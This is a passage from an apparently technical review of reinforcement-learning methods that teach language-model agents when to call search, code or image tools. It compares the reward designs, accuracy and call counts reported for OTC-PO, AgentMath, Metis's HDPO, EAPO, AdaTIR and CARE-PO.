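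| Bamboogle | 37.5 / 3.64 | – | 39.1 / 1.83 | 25.0 / 0.78 |

Compared with Search-R1 under PPO, OTC-GRPO made 70% fewer searches on Natural Questions and lost half a point of accuracy. On HotpotQA it made 73% fewer and lost 1.4 points. Part of that saving comes from the change of algorithm. The revised version of the paper, from the end of May 2025, includes Search-R1 under GRPO, which already searched much less. Against this baseline, OTC-GRPO saved 42% and 52% of the searches and scored higher on both sets. (The empty cell is for a pair of figures that the paper prints identically for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, probably by mistake.)

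Two other differences may make OTC-PO look better than it is. Wang and colleagues reworded the agent's instructions to tell it to make every search count, so some of the saving could come from the prompt. Their PPO copy of Search-R1 also averaged more than four searches on two datasets. Jin and colleagues' limit of four actions would not allow that, so the two projects must have applied or counted the limit differently.

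OTC-GRPO's accuracy stayed within about a point of the PPO copy's on the three sets whose questions mostly need one fact, but it was lower on all four sets that need several facts. OTC-GRPO averaged about one search on those four sets, and an agent that has learned to stop after one search can't complete a chain of two. OTC-PPO searched more on these four sets than on the other three and scored higher than Search-R1 on all four, so a reward for few calls can still allow a second search.

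The benefit also depends on model size. With 3 billion parameters, OTC-PPO scored lower than Search-R1 under PPO on six sets, including Natural Questions (35.5% against 40.3%), and tied on Bamboogle. OTC-GRPO, however, beat its GRPO baseline on all seven sets. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, Wang and colleagues softened their aim from "minimal" calls to "less" and wrote that accuracy holds "especially for the larger models". However, OTC-PO later collapsed in a larger model.

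The mathematics results rest on too few problems to settle much. The paper compares code-running agents trained with OTC-GRPO and ToRL on AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. In the paper's first version, the 1.5-billion-parameter OTC-GRPO agent solved 20.0% of the 2024 problems and ToRL solved 26.7%. The revision lowers ToRL's score to 23.3%, which reduces the gap from two problems to one. This is the same 14.2% relative drop that *AdaTIR* (2026) later cited against OTC. With 7 billion parameters, both agents solved 36.7% of the 2024 problems, but OTC-GRPO averaged 0.7 calls and ToRL 2.1. On the 2025 problems, OTC-GRPO again solved one fewer.

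Wang and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that heavy tool use, which they call cognitive offloading, holds back a model's own reasoning, and that making fewer calls develops it. The equal score at 7 billion parameters fits that view. But in the search experiments, the agent's responses got shorter as it made fewer calls, so it wasn't replacing searches with more written reasoning. It may instead have stopped making searches that didn't affect the answer.

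### Correct answers per call

Wang and colleagues define tool productivity as the number of correct answers divided by the total number of calls. On Natural Questions, it rises from 0.136 for Search-R1 under PPO to 0.448 for OTC-GRPO, because OTC-GRPO makes far fewer calls and is almost as accurate.

Bamboogle shows how the measure can mislead. Every Bamboogle figure in the paper is a multiple of 1/64, to within rounding, which suggests a test of 64 questions. On that reading, Search-R1 got 24 right with 233 searches, and OTC-GRPO got 16 right with 50. Productivity tripled, from 0.10 to 0.32, while accuracy fell by a third. (With so few questions, luck could explain part of the fall.)

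Which agent is better depends on how much a right answer is worth, which productivity doesn't take into account. Search-R1 made 183 more searches than OTC-GRPO and got eight more answers right. At 3 cents a search, each extra right answer cost 69 cents, so Search-R1 is the better choice if a right answer is worth a dollar, but not if it is worth 20 cents. OTC-PPO got 25 answers right with 117 searches, which makes it better than Search-R1 at either value, but its productivity of 0.21 is lower than OTC-GRPO's.

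An agent can also raise its productivity by making almost no calls. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 18.1% of questions correctly without search. If it made one search per 100 questions, its productivity would be about 18, roughly 40 times that of OTC-GRPO on Natural Questions.

*ASTRA* (2026) tested a similar ratio as a training reward, on jobs with a known list of sub-tasks. When the reward was the number of sub-tasks solved per call, the agent's conversations with its tools became much shorter. The conversations grew until training collapsed when the reward was the share of required sub-tasks solved, with no penalty for calls. Training was stable when the reward was the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

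### AgentMath and a bonus for calls

Some developers have rewarded calls rather than discouraged them. In *S1-VL* (2026), a paper on a model for scientific images, part of the reward gave full marks for zero calls, and the model stopped using tools. The developers then changed that part to give full marks for exactly one call, less for two or more, and nothing for zero. They also added a bonus for making any call.

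*AgentMath* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) rewards tool calls throughout a long solution. Its agent writes and runs code while solving competition problems. A correct answer scores 1, plus 0.1 if the agent ran any code and 0.01 for each run, so a correct answer with six calls scores 1.16. The bonus can't exceed 1, and a wrong answer scores 0.

They tested this reward by training the same 8-billion-parameter model for 100 updates in three ways. The results are averages over the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems:

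| Reward | Accuracy | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 5.4 |
| Correctness only | 60.2% | 5.7 |
| Bonus for calls in every answer | 61.4% | 6.2 |
| Bonus for calls in correct answers only | 62.6% | 6.3 |

The bonus for calls in correct answers raised accuracy by 2.4 points, with 0.6 more calls. Tool productivity fell from 0.106 to 0.099, so the more accurate agent scores worse on that measure. The gain is modest, about one and a half problems in 60, and Luo and colleagues give only one result for each reward. Still, this direct test of a reward that favours more calls is evidence against the idea that fewer are always better. Rewarding calls in wrong answers didn't cause the excess seen in *OpenReward*, perhaps because the bonus was small. A wrong answer with six calls received a reward of 0.16, far less than any right answer.

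*LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a similar bonus for searches that require many steps. The bonus grows with each call up to 30 but never exceeds 15% of the accuracy reward, and an answer that earns no accuracy reward gets no bonus. It is meant to keep the agent from giving up before it has found enough evidence, a problem that penalizing calls would make worse.

These results conflict with OTC-PO's less than the opposite signs of the rewards suggest. Search-R1's surplus searches often added nothing because the agent could already answer the question. Luo and colleagues had removed many trivial calls before reinforcement learning began by discarding training examples with five or fewer lines of code. They judged most of these examples too easy to need a program. Most of the remaining calls replaced calculations the model was likely to get wrong.

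The number of calls is also a poor measure of how much compute AgentMath uses. After reinforcement learning, a version with code used about 27,200 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and solved 76.2%. A version that reasoned only in text used about 32,300 and solved 68.7%, although Luo and colleagues had trained it for more than three times as many updates. With code, the model could run a short program instead of writing out a long calculation. A reward that penalizes calls but not tokens would push the agent toward writing out the calculation.

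## Metis, an image-reading agent trained on accuracy and economy separately

OTC-PO multiplies its efficiency score by correctness, so an agent earns no efficiency reward for avoiding tools if its answer is wrong. Metis, which a team at Alibaba released in April 2026, is trained on accuracy and economy separately. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses hierarchical decoupled policy optimization (HDPO), which scores each rollout on both, computes a separate advantage from each score, and combines the advantages only in the update.

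Metis has 8 billion parameters and answers questions about images. It can run Python code, for instance to crop and enlarge part of a picture, and it can search the web using words or the image itself. Similar agents often call a tool when the picture already contains the answer. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked what a glove in a photo was made of. It wrote a program that only reloaded and displayed the same photo. A model without tools got the answer on its first try.

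### What happens when one reward covers both aims

The simplest remedy is to add an economy score to the accuracy reward:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha R_{\text{tool}}.$$

Let the economy score be $1/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the number of calls, so that no calls score 1, one call scores 0.5 and three calls score 0.25. If $\Delta$ stands for a rollout's difference from the group average, its advantage under GRPO is

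$$A = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha\,\Delta R_{\text{tool}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{acc}}^2 + 2\alpha\,\text{Cov}(R_{\text{acc}},R_{\text{tool}}) + \alpha^2\sigma_{\text{tool}}^2}}.$$

When $\alpha$ is small, the denominator is close to $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$, the spread in accuracy. Two right answers with different numbers of calls then differ in advantage by only $\alpha$ times the gap in their economy scores, divided by that spread. Here are four rollouts of a question that needs a tool:

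| Rollout | Answer | Calls | Economy score | Advantage, α = 0.1 | Advantage, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | 0.50 | +1.03 | +1.61 |
| B | right | 3 | 0.25 | +0.97 | −1.15 |
| C | wrong | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.23 |
| D | wrong | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.23 |

At the small weight, A's two saved calls are worth 0.05, which is tiny compared with the gap of about 2 between right and wrong answers. At the large weight, the update discourages B's right answer more than the two wrong guesses. Yan and colleagues warn that a wrong answer without calls can earn the same reward as a right answer with many. With this economy score, that happens only if the weight is above 1, but with a flat penalty of 0.15 per call, it happens at about seven calls.

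Penalizing tool calls only when the answer is right, as OTC-PO does, avoids rewarding wrong guesses made with few calls, but it can still discourage right answers. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with a length penalty, in which three right answers earn 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 and three wrong answers earn 0. The penalty lowers the third right answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17.

The derivation proves less than it seems to, because any objective with a small enough weight has a small effect, including HDPO's economy term. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.4 in the table would widen the gap between A and B from 0.05 to 0.27 and still leave both well ahead of the wrong guesses. The harder problem is that the same $\alpha$ has a different effect in each group, because dividing by the spread in accuracy magnifies the penalty most when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all wrong.

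### Groups in which every rollout is right

If all the answers are right, accuracy doesn't vary. Both $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$ and the covariance are zero, and the formula shrinks to

$$A = \frac{\alpha\,\Delta R_{\text{tool}}}{\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{tool}}} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{tool}}}{\sigma_{\text{tool}}}.$$

The penalty's weight cancels, so even a tiny penalty has its full effect, as in the earlier GRPO example with four right answers. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cancellation for penalties on long reasoning.

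The drowning argument therefore holds only for groups with mixed results. This is a serious limit, because needless calls are most common on questions the model can answer unaided, where whole groups tend to be right. An added penalty of almost any size should cut calls sharply on those questions. Yan and colleagues write that their derivation explains why combined rewards "fundamentally fail to curb blind tool invocation", but it explains this only for questions the model sometimes gets wrong.

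Their choice of training questions made such groups more common. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled eight attempts at each question and kept only the questions with both successes and failures. Chang and colleagues prefer DAPO, a variant of GRPO that applies this filter to groups throughout training, because the penalty's weight then continues to determine how much the penalty counts. Filtering only once, before training, can't guarantee this, since the model gets every attempt right on more questions as it improves.

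### HDPO step by step

1. The model makes 16 rollouts of a question.
2. Each rollout earns an accuracy reward: 0.9 if another language model judges the answer right, plus 0.1 if the output follows the required format. GRPO turns these rewards into accuracy advantages over all 16 rollouts.
3. Each right rollout also earns the economy score $1/(T+1)$. Wrong rollouts score 0.
4. The algorithm computes economy advantages among the right rollouts only, and only if there are at least two. Every other rollout gets an economy advantage of zero.
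5. The update gives accuracy a weight of 1 and economy a weight of 0.15. Each part has its own cap on how far a token's probability can move. Until a cap takes effect, this is the same as adding the weighted advantages.

For the four rollouts above, HDPO gives these values:

| Rollout | Accuracy advantage | Economy advantage | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, 1 call) | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.15 |
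| B (right, 3 calls) | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.85 |
| C and D (wrong, 0 calls) | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

A now leads B by 0.30, and both stay far ahead of the guesses. The economy comparison includes only correct rollouts. If C and D were included with scores of 0, they would lower the average, and B would get an economy advantage of +0.30 for its three calls instead of −1.

In the earlier example of four right answers, one of them with a search, HDPO's accuracy advantages are all zero. The economy advantages are weighted by 0.15, which gives +0.09 to each answer without a search and −0.26 to the one with it. A combined reward would give +0.58 and −1.73. Compared with a combined reward, HDPO strengthens a small penalty on tool use in groups that mix right and wrong answers, and weakens it in groups where every answer is right.

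HDPO doesn't fully protect correct answers, though. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when 15 of 16 answers are right, correct but longer-than-average ones may get negative advantages under a combined reward. Under HDPO, if one of the 15 correct rollouts makes a single tool call and the others make none, its total advantage is also negative, at about −0.30. Weights can also still cancel within the accuracy reward. If all 16 answers are right and one has a formatting error, that error counts at full strength despite its weight of 0.1.

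Economy starts to matter as the model improves because the economy comparison requires at least two right answers. If the model has a 2% chance of answering a question correctly, 16 rollouts contain at least two right answers only 4% of the time. At 10% the figure is 49%, and at 30% it is 97%. Yan and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, in which the model learns to be correct and then to be efficient. Their filter must weaken this effect, because the comparison already applies in about 61% of groups at a success rate of one in eight, the lowest the filter could record for a question it kept. The pressure for economy still grows during training, since more rollouts enter the comparison as accuracy rises.

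### Training and results

Metis starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images, and is first trained to imitate tool-using trajectories from earlier projects. Yan and colleagues ran all the code in those trajectories and discarded any trajectory whose code failed or gave results different from those recorded. They also removed questions that the starting model solved in all eight attempts without tools. Another model then removed trajectories with pointless calls, such as rotating an image that was already clear. The agent's instructions also tell it not to call tools to confirm what it already knows. Several things besides HDPO therefore discourage needless calls.

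The reinforcement learning used about 5,000 questions: 45% on visual detail, 36% on search and 19% on mathematics and general reasoning. The table shows how accuracy (in percent) changed with the weight on economy. V\* and HRBench test how well a model reads small details in large images, CharXiv tests reasoning about charts, and MathVista tests mathematics problems that include pictures.

| Training | V\* | HRBench 4K | HRBench 8K | CharXiv reasoning | MathVista |
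|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 76.3 |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| HDPO, weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| HDPO, weight 0.15 (Metis) | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| HDPO, weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

Metis beat accuracy-only training on all five tests, by 1.1 to 3.1 points. Training with the other two weights beat accuracy-only training on four tests but did worse on V\*. V\* has only 191 questions, so Metis's lead there amounts to about five answers, and the apparent peak at a weight of 0.15 could partly be luck. Still, most of the evidence suggests that training for economy did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it.

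Metis averaged 66.9% on five mathematics and logic tests, compared with 59.4% for the starting model. Most of that gain comes from WeMath, where the score rose from 38.8% to 65.2%. The average gain on the other four tests was 2.8 points. Yan and colleagues credit HDPO for the WeMath result, but they didn't include WeMath in the comparison with GRPO, so the training data could explain it equally well.

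A more important gap is that the comparison varies only the weight on economy and includes no version of Metis trained on a combined reward, the method HDPO is meant to replace. Better evidence for separate advantages comes from *GDPO* (2026), in which Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia trained two models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Compared with adding the accuracy and length rewards before normalizing, normalizing them separately raised accuracy on AIME by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for the other, and kept more answers short. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, wasn't an adequate substitute, since a model trained that way never reliably learned the required format on a tool-calling task. However, *GDPO* compares all the rollouts in a group, so its results don't test HDPO's restriction to right answers. *Continual Tool-Space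 Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents* (2026) has since adopted HDPO to teach agents to use new tools.

### What the fall from 98% to 2% measures

In their code release, Yan and colleagues advertise a fall in tool calls from 98% to 2%. The 98% comes from a model trained by standard GRPO, with no penalty for tool calls, and the 2% from Metis, which was trained with HDPO. The comparison therefore doesn't show how far a combined penalty would have cut calls.

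The figures are probably the share of questions on which the agent calls a tool, since that is how Yan and colleagues report other agents' rates, which are above 80% or 90%. They don't name the test behind the two figures. They also describe the 2% as tool invocations in one place and as redundant tool invocations in another. Those would be different measures, because an agent could make redundant calls on 2% of questions and useful ones on many more.

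The paper attributes Metis's CharXiv score to cropping and searching, and its WeMath score to running code. But if Metis called tools on only 2% of questions throughout, those calls could correct at most 2% of answers, which is too few to explain its gains over the starting model of 7.8 points on CharXiv and 26.4 on WeMath. Either Metis used tools much more often on those tests, or training improved what it can do without them.

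The second explanation has independent support. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, one of them an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, to crop and zoom. They tested each model with and without the tool at 21 points in training. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. Training reduced the errors that the tool caused but did little to improve how well the models used it to correct answers they got wrong without it.

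Guo and colleagues found something similar in Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents whose data went into Metis, on tests that include 12 of Metis's 13. They compared each agent with a copy told not to use tools and with a separate model trained to reason only in text. One or both of these solved 93% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96% of those that Thyme did. Those figures are somewhat higher because either model could match the agent. But when DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it was right and its copy wrong in 9.3% of cases, and the reverse happened in 9.4%, so an agent that almost never calls a tool on such tests loses very little accuracy.

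### Questions that need outside facts

None of the 13 benchmarks used to evaluate Metis tests search, although more than a third of its reinforcement learning questions involved search. Yan and colleagues give examples of useful searches, including one in which Metis recognizes the Tomb of Cyrus the Great and looks up the width of its inner chamber. These examples show that Metis can still search when it lacks a fact, but not how reliably it does so.

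In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B without tools averaged 81.4% on V\* and HRBench, which test visual detail, but only 24.4% on four sets that call for search. Long and colleagues trained an agent of the same size, with cropping and two kinds of search, that reached 83.4% and 60.6%. The gain was 2 points on visual detail and 36 points on search. Tool calls on only 2% of questions couldn't produce a 36-point gain, so Metis's low rate of tool use can't be a target for search tasks.

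*Search-RSI* (2026), which trains an agent that searches with images and text, suggests a more suitable rate. Its agent mostly makes two to four calls per question on several common sets of image questions that need outside facts, and five to twelve on harder sets. Needless searching is a problem on such tasks too. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) found that removing its penalty raised tool use only mildly in mathematics but sharply in question answering.

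HDPO might carry over better than the 2% figure, because it reduces the pressure to limit tool calls where the model is often wrong. In a large group where half the rollouts use a tool and half don't, if the model is right 24% of the time unaided, HDPO's formulas favor using the tool once it raises that chance to about 27%, whether the tool users each make one call or three. If the model is right 60% of the time unaided, the tool has to raise the chance to about 69%.

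On the easier questions, the required gain grows as calls become rare. If only one rollout in 16 makes a call, the 69% rises to about 78%, because a single rollout with a call stands out more among the right answers. If the model is right 80% of the time unaided, even a call that guaranteed the right answer would score worse on average than making no call. HDPO could therefore drive rare but useful calls toward zero. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a related failure in which length penalties, even when applied only to right answers, can make those answers too short and lead training to collapse. Its remedy is to relax the pressure for economy whenever accuracy falls, whereas HDPO keeps the weight fixed.

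## EAPO, learning from attempts made without tools

HDPO compares right answers that used different numbers of calls, so it has nothing to compare when every rollout in a group makes the same number of calls. This can happen with trained agents. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaSearch* that the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent searched on every test question, although it answered 27.6% of them correctly when told to rely on memory.

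*Learning When Not to Act* introduced EAPO (Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization) in June 2026. EAPO provides the missing comparison by having the agent attempt every question both with and without tools during training. If the agent succeeds without tools, the reward treats tool calls on that question as unnecessary.

### How EAPO scores an attempt

The agent makes 16 rollouts for each question, at least two of them without tools. In the rollouts without tools, the instructions forbid tool use, and the program does not run any call the agent writes anyway.

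The penalty for a call then depends on how hard the question is for the agent. Let $d$ be the share of the 16 rollouts that are wrong, $c$ the number of calls in a rollout, and $c_{\min}$ the fewest calls in any correct rollout of the group. A correct answer earns

$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c-c_{\min})},$$

and a wrong one earns 0. OTC-PO estimates its minimum in a similar way, but under EAPO the agent always tries zero calls. Here are an easy and a hard question:

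| Question | Rollouts | Answer | Calls | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | right | 0 (tools off) | 1.00 | +2.18 |
| Easy | 9 | right | 1 | 0.45 | +0.09 |
| Easy | 3 | right | 2 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
| Easy | 2 | wrong | 1 | 0 | −1.59 |
| Hard | 2 | wrong | 0 (tools off) | 0 | −0.48 |
| Hard | 1 | right | 2 | 1.00 | +2.34 |
| Hard | 1 | right | 3 | 0.88 | +2.00 |
| Hard | 1 | right | 4 | 0.84 | +1.88 |
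| Hard | 11 | wrong | 2 to 4 | 0 | −0.48 |

On the easy question, two of the 16 rollouts fail, so $d$ is 0.125. Some rollouts succeed without tools, so the minimum is zero calls, and a right answer with one call gets a reward of 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.37 = 0.45. On the hard question, $d$ is 0.81 and the minimum is two calls, so two extra calls lower the reward by only 0.16. The update reinforces all three right answers to the hard question but discourages right answers with two calls on the easy one.

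As a side effect, the formula can reduce the penalty for bad formatting when a rollout calls tools. A badly formatted rollout starts from −1, and the formula multiplies that by the same factor. On the easy question, such a rollout scores −1 with no calls and −0.24 with two.

EAPO also changes how much each token counts in the update, according to the probability the model gave it. In each stretch between calls, the 20% of tokens with the lowest probability get 1.5 times the usual weight if the final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the 20% with the highest probability get the extra weight instead. This is meant to reinforce unlikely choices that worked and correct likely ones that failed. But the weighting depends on whether the answer is right, not on the sign of the advantage. The right answers with two calls on the easy question have a negative advantage, so the extra weight discourages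 their low-probability tokens more strongly.

### Results, and which part produces them

The EAPO experiments trained three models that could search a fixed copy of Wikipedia and run Python. All three first learned to imitate about 10,000 examples of tool use. The table gives average scores and tool calls per question on five sets of mathematics problems and four sets of questions that need several facts. Scores on the multi-fact questions are F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer.

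| Model | Mathematics, GRPO | Mathematics, EAPO | Search questions, GRPO | Search questions, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 51.7 / 1.13 | 55.0 / 0.97 | 36.3 / 2.54 | 42.9 / 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 / 0.96 | 63.5 / 0.99 | 46.8 / 2.87 | 51.6 / 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 / 1.11 | 55.1 / 0.99 | 48.7 / 3.04 | 52.2 / 2.11 |

The developers report relative gains of 7% to 10% over GRPO, or 3.9 to 4.8 points, with 18% to 25% fewer tool calls. Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement on search questions comes from one dataset, 2Wiki, where F1 rose from 45.0 to 58.6. On HotpotQA, F1 fell slightly, from 54.4 to 54.1.

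Nearly all the saved calls are searches. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the EAPO agent solved 92.0% of the problems and still made 1.01 calls per problem. Calls should be easiest to save there, since the 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.2% by reasoning in text before any of this training. The agent may have kept making calls because the rollouts without tools came from a different instruction. Reinforcing them teaches the agent to answer directly when told to, and that habit may not carry over to the ordinary instructions.

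The developers removed parts of the method one at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Version | HotpotQA, F1 / calls | MATH, accuracy / calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full EAPO | 54.1 / 1.99 | 90.0 / 1.03 |
| No imitation beforehand | 32.7 / 2.03 | 75.4 / 1.12 |
| No penalty for calls | 51.2 / 3.49 | 87.6 / 1.06 |
| No token weighting | 51.4 / 1.48 | 86.6 / 0.99 |

Imitation matters most for accuracy. The penalty causes the drop in searches and also seems to help accuracy a little. Token weighting adds about three points on each set, but the agent searches more with it.

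The paper doesn't test a version that removes only the rollouts without tools, which are its new idea. The version with no penalty apparently kept them, and it searched more than the GRPO agent did (3.49 times versus 2.62), so those rollouts don't reduce searching by themselves. It's unclear whether the penalty would work as well without them.

### Estimating need from difficulty, past successes or labels

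AdaTIR, from January 2026, uses only a problem's difficulty to estimate whether tools are needed. Its agent solves mathematics problems and may run code in every rollout. If more than a fifth of the rollouts for a problem are correct, the correct ones are penalized for their tool calls. Otherwise, there is no penalty. Difficulty therefore only turns the penalty on or off. The penalty is a separate advantage term, capped to stay smaller than the accuracy advantage, so a correct answer in a group with both right and wrong answers still gets a positive total advantage.

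For a 7-billion-parameter model, *AdaTIR* reports that calls per GSM8K problem fell from 0.83 to 0.02, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the 2024 AIME problems, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. But when the developers applied the method to Search-R1, searches fell only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. They suggest that the training was too short and that such questions need outside facts more often. The search agent may also have had too few attempts without searches for comparison. It searched about once on nearly every question, whereas the GRPO agent's average of 0.83 calls on GSM8K means that at least 17% of its attempts made no call. Adding attempts without tools would therefore help the search agent more.

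Difficulty is also a poor guide to whether a question needs a tool. If one search always finds the answer, the question looks easy by AdaTIR's measure even if the agent could never answer it from memory. Hard questions can also need no tool. *$R^2$* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) compared attempts with and without tools on seven sets of image questions. In every set, including two whose makers had picked hard questions, at least 19.6% of the questions needed no tool.

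AdaTIR's comparison with OTC-PO uses different call limits. AdaTIR's agent was allowed one call per problem, while OTC-PO's results came from a run that allowed three. AdaTIR solved 33.3% of the 2024 AIME problems with 0.5 calls per problem, and OTC-PO solved 20.0% with 1.1. ToRL, which does not penalize calls, solved 26.7% with 0.9 calls under the one-call limit, so the limit alone was enough to beat OTC-PO on both measures. AdaTIR solved two more of the 30 problems than ToRL did.

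Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *LightSearcher* that they penalize extra calls only on questions the model can answer from memory. But their formula, like OTC-PO's, compares the number of searches behind each correct answer with the fewest that have worked on that question so far. It therefore penalizes a third search even on a question that needs two, and it can't penalize a needless search that the agent always makes.

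LightSearcher also gives the agent written advice during training. Another language model compares good and bad attempts and writes guidelines, which go into the agent's instructions along with a successful example. On HotpotQA, the full method scored an F1 of 54.1 with 1.62 searches, and removing the penalty gave 54.5 with 2.06. With the penalty but without the advice or the example, the agent made 1.03 searches, and one is often too few for HotpotQA. Its F1 was 49.3, below the 51.3 that plain GRPO scored with 2.16 searches.

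Labeling tasks in advance avoids having to estimate during training whether they need tools. In *ToolCUA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing, or by calling tools that do several steps at once. Before training, a stronger model attempted each task 32 times with tools and 32 times without. The developers labeled a task "helped" if the success rate was clearly higher with tools and "not helped" if it was clearly lower, and dropped tasks with no clear difference. People checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 91.7% of the "helped" labels and 80.0% of the "not helped" labels.

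During training, a successful attempt earns a bonus of 0.4 if the agent used at least one tool on a task where tools help, or no tools on a task where they don't. A separate bonus favours short attempts. Giving five other models access to tools lowered their scores on a benchmark of desktop tasks, but ToolCUA scored 46.8% with tools and 42.9% without. It made almost no tool calls on the tasks where tools don't help.

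However, the labels describe what helped the stronger model, which may differ from what helps the agent. ToolCUA completed 45.8% of the benchmark tasks where tools are supposed to help, but its rate of successful tool use on them was 15.1%. If that rate counts completed tasks in which the agent called a tool, as the benchmark's other figures suggest, the agent completed about two thirds of its successful tasks without one. A tool might well have made those tasks quicker, but the agent didn't need one to finish them.

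A label for a whole task also can't identify which of its calls were useful. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a small language model judge each call from the question and the text of the call, which takes little compute. The paper defines a call as necessary if a competent model couldn't answer without it, so the judgment is again about another model's abilities. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the program saves the state of a task partway through and tries every available action from there. This shows what each choice leads to, but the extra attempts require more compute.

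### Luck, knowledge and outdated memory

An agent that answers correctly without a tool may have guessed. Suppose the question is which of two films came out first, and the agent doesn't know. There is a 75% chance that at least one of its two attempts without tools will be right, and one success is enough for EAPO to set the minimum at zero. Suppose also that one search raises the agent's chance of being right from 50% to 90%. Under EAPO's formula, searching then earns about 0.53 on average and guessing earns 0.50, so the reward barely favours searching.

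Separating luck from knowledge takes more attempts and a stricter rule. With eight attempts and at most one miss allowed, an agent that tosses a coin passes with probability (1 + 8) / 2⁸, or 3.5%. An agent that knows the answer well enough to be right 95% of the time passes with probability 0.95⁸ + 8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷, or 94.3%. The number needed depends on how easy the question is to guess:

| Chance of being right without real knowledge | Attempts without tools | Misses allowed | Passes without knowledge | Passes with knowledge |
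|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1 | 2.8% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 8 | 1 | 3.5% | 94.3% |
| 80% | 50 | 5 | 4.8% | 96.2% |

Three attempts are enough for a question with many possible answers, and about eight for a choice between two. The last row concerns partial knowledge. At the earlier prices of 20 cents for a right answer and 3 cents for a search, only an agent with less than an 85% chance of being right can gain by searching. Telling an 80% chance from a 95% chance takes about 50 attempts, and EAPO's whole group has only 16.

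Other projects use more attempts than EAPO. *AdaTooler-V* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had a larger model try each image or video question eight times with tools and eight times without. It did this only once, before training, but an agent's need for tools can change as it trains. In *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between updates 100 and 300.

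Tang and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison during training, using one group of rollouts with search and one without. They penalize every search only if the number of successes without searching reaches a set threshold. If the agent succeeds only with search, they penalize only the searches beyond the smallest number that led to a success. They don't penalize searches in unclear cases, so a single lucky guess need not make searching look unnecessary. Their 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 42.9% and 1.25 for Search-R1.

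More attempts without tools don't reveal that an agent's memory is outdated. An agent asked for the current prime minister may name a former one in all 50 attempts. If the reference answer is equally old, training counts all 50 as correct and teaches the agent not to search. EAPO's search tool wouldn't reveal the change either, because it uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A developer could add questions whose answers changed after the model's original training data ended, and score them against current answers. The agent would then get them wrong from memory and right by searching, as long as the search engine is also up to date.

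## CARE-PO, a price per call set by the difficulty of the task

EAPO checks whether an agent can answer without tools, but on a long task the agent usually needs some of its calls and wastes others. *CARE-PO*, a paper from November 2026, starts by identifying the wasted calls. It collected 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, at GAIA, a test of long tasks that require several tools. Another language model then marked every call that the agent could have dropped, or merged with a neighbouring one, without losing the evidence for its answer. It found at least one such call in 183 attempts (82.8%) and judged 68% of all calls removable. The larger model was only slightly less wasteful, with a removable call in 80.2% of its attempts, against 85.7% for the smaller one.

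Agents seem to waste less on shorter tasks. Long and colleagues had a judge label 300 attempts by an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to answer image questions. The attempts averaged about two calls each. The judge found 63.8% of the calls both necessary and used. Only 4.9% were redundant, while 24.6% were to the wrong tool.

### Three kinds of waste

CARE-PO's developers sort the waste in the GAIA attempts into three kinds. An attempt can show more than one.

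| Kind of waste | Share of the 183 wasteful attempts | Wrong answers among those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that return nothing new and relevant | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeats of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Searches elsewhere while a useful clue goes unused | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The first kind includes checking a fact that the agent has already confirmed, as Search-R1 did with McComb. In one attempt that shows all three kinds, the 9-billion-parameter model made 20 calls, and five of them advanced the task. Six searches returned a link to a World Bank table with the figures the model needed. The model never opened the table and ran out of calls before giving an answer.

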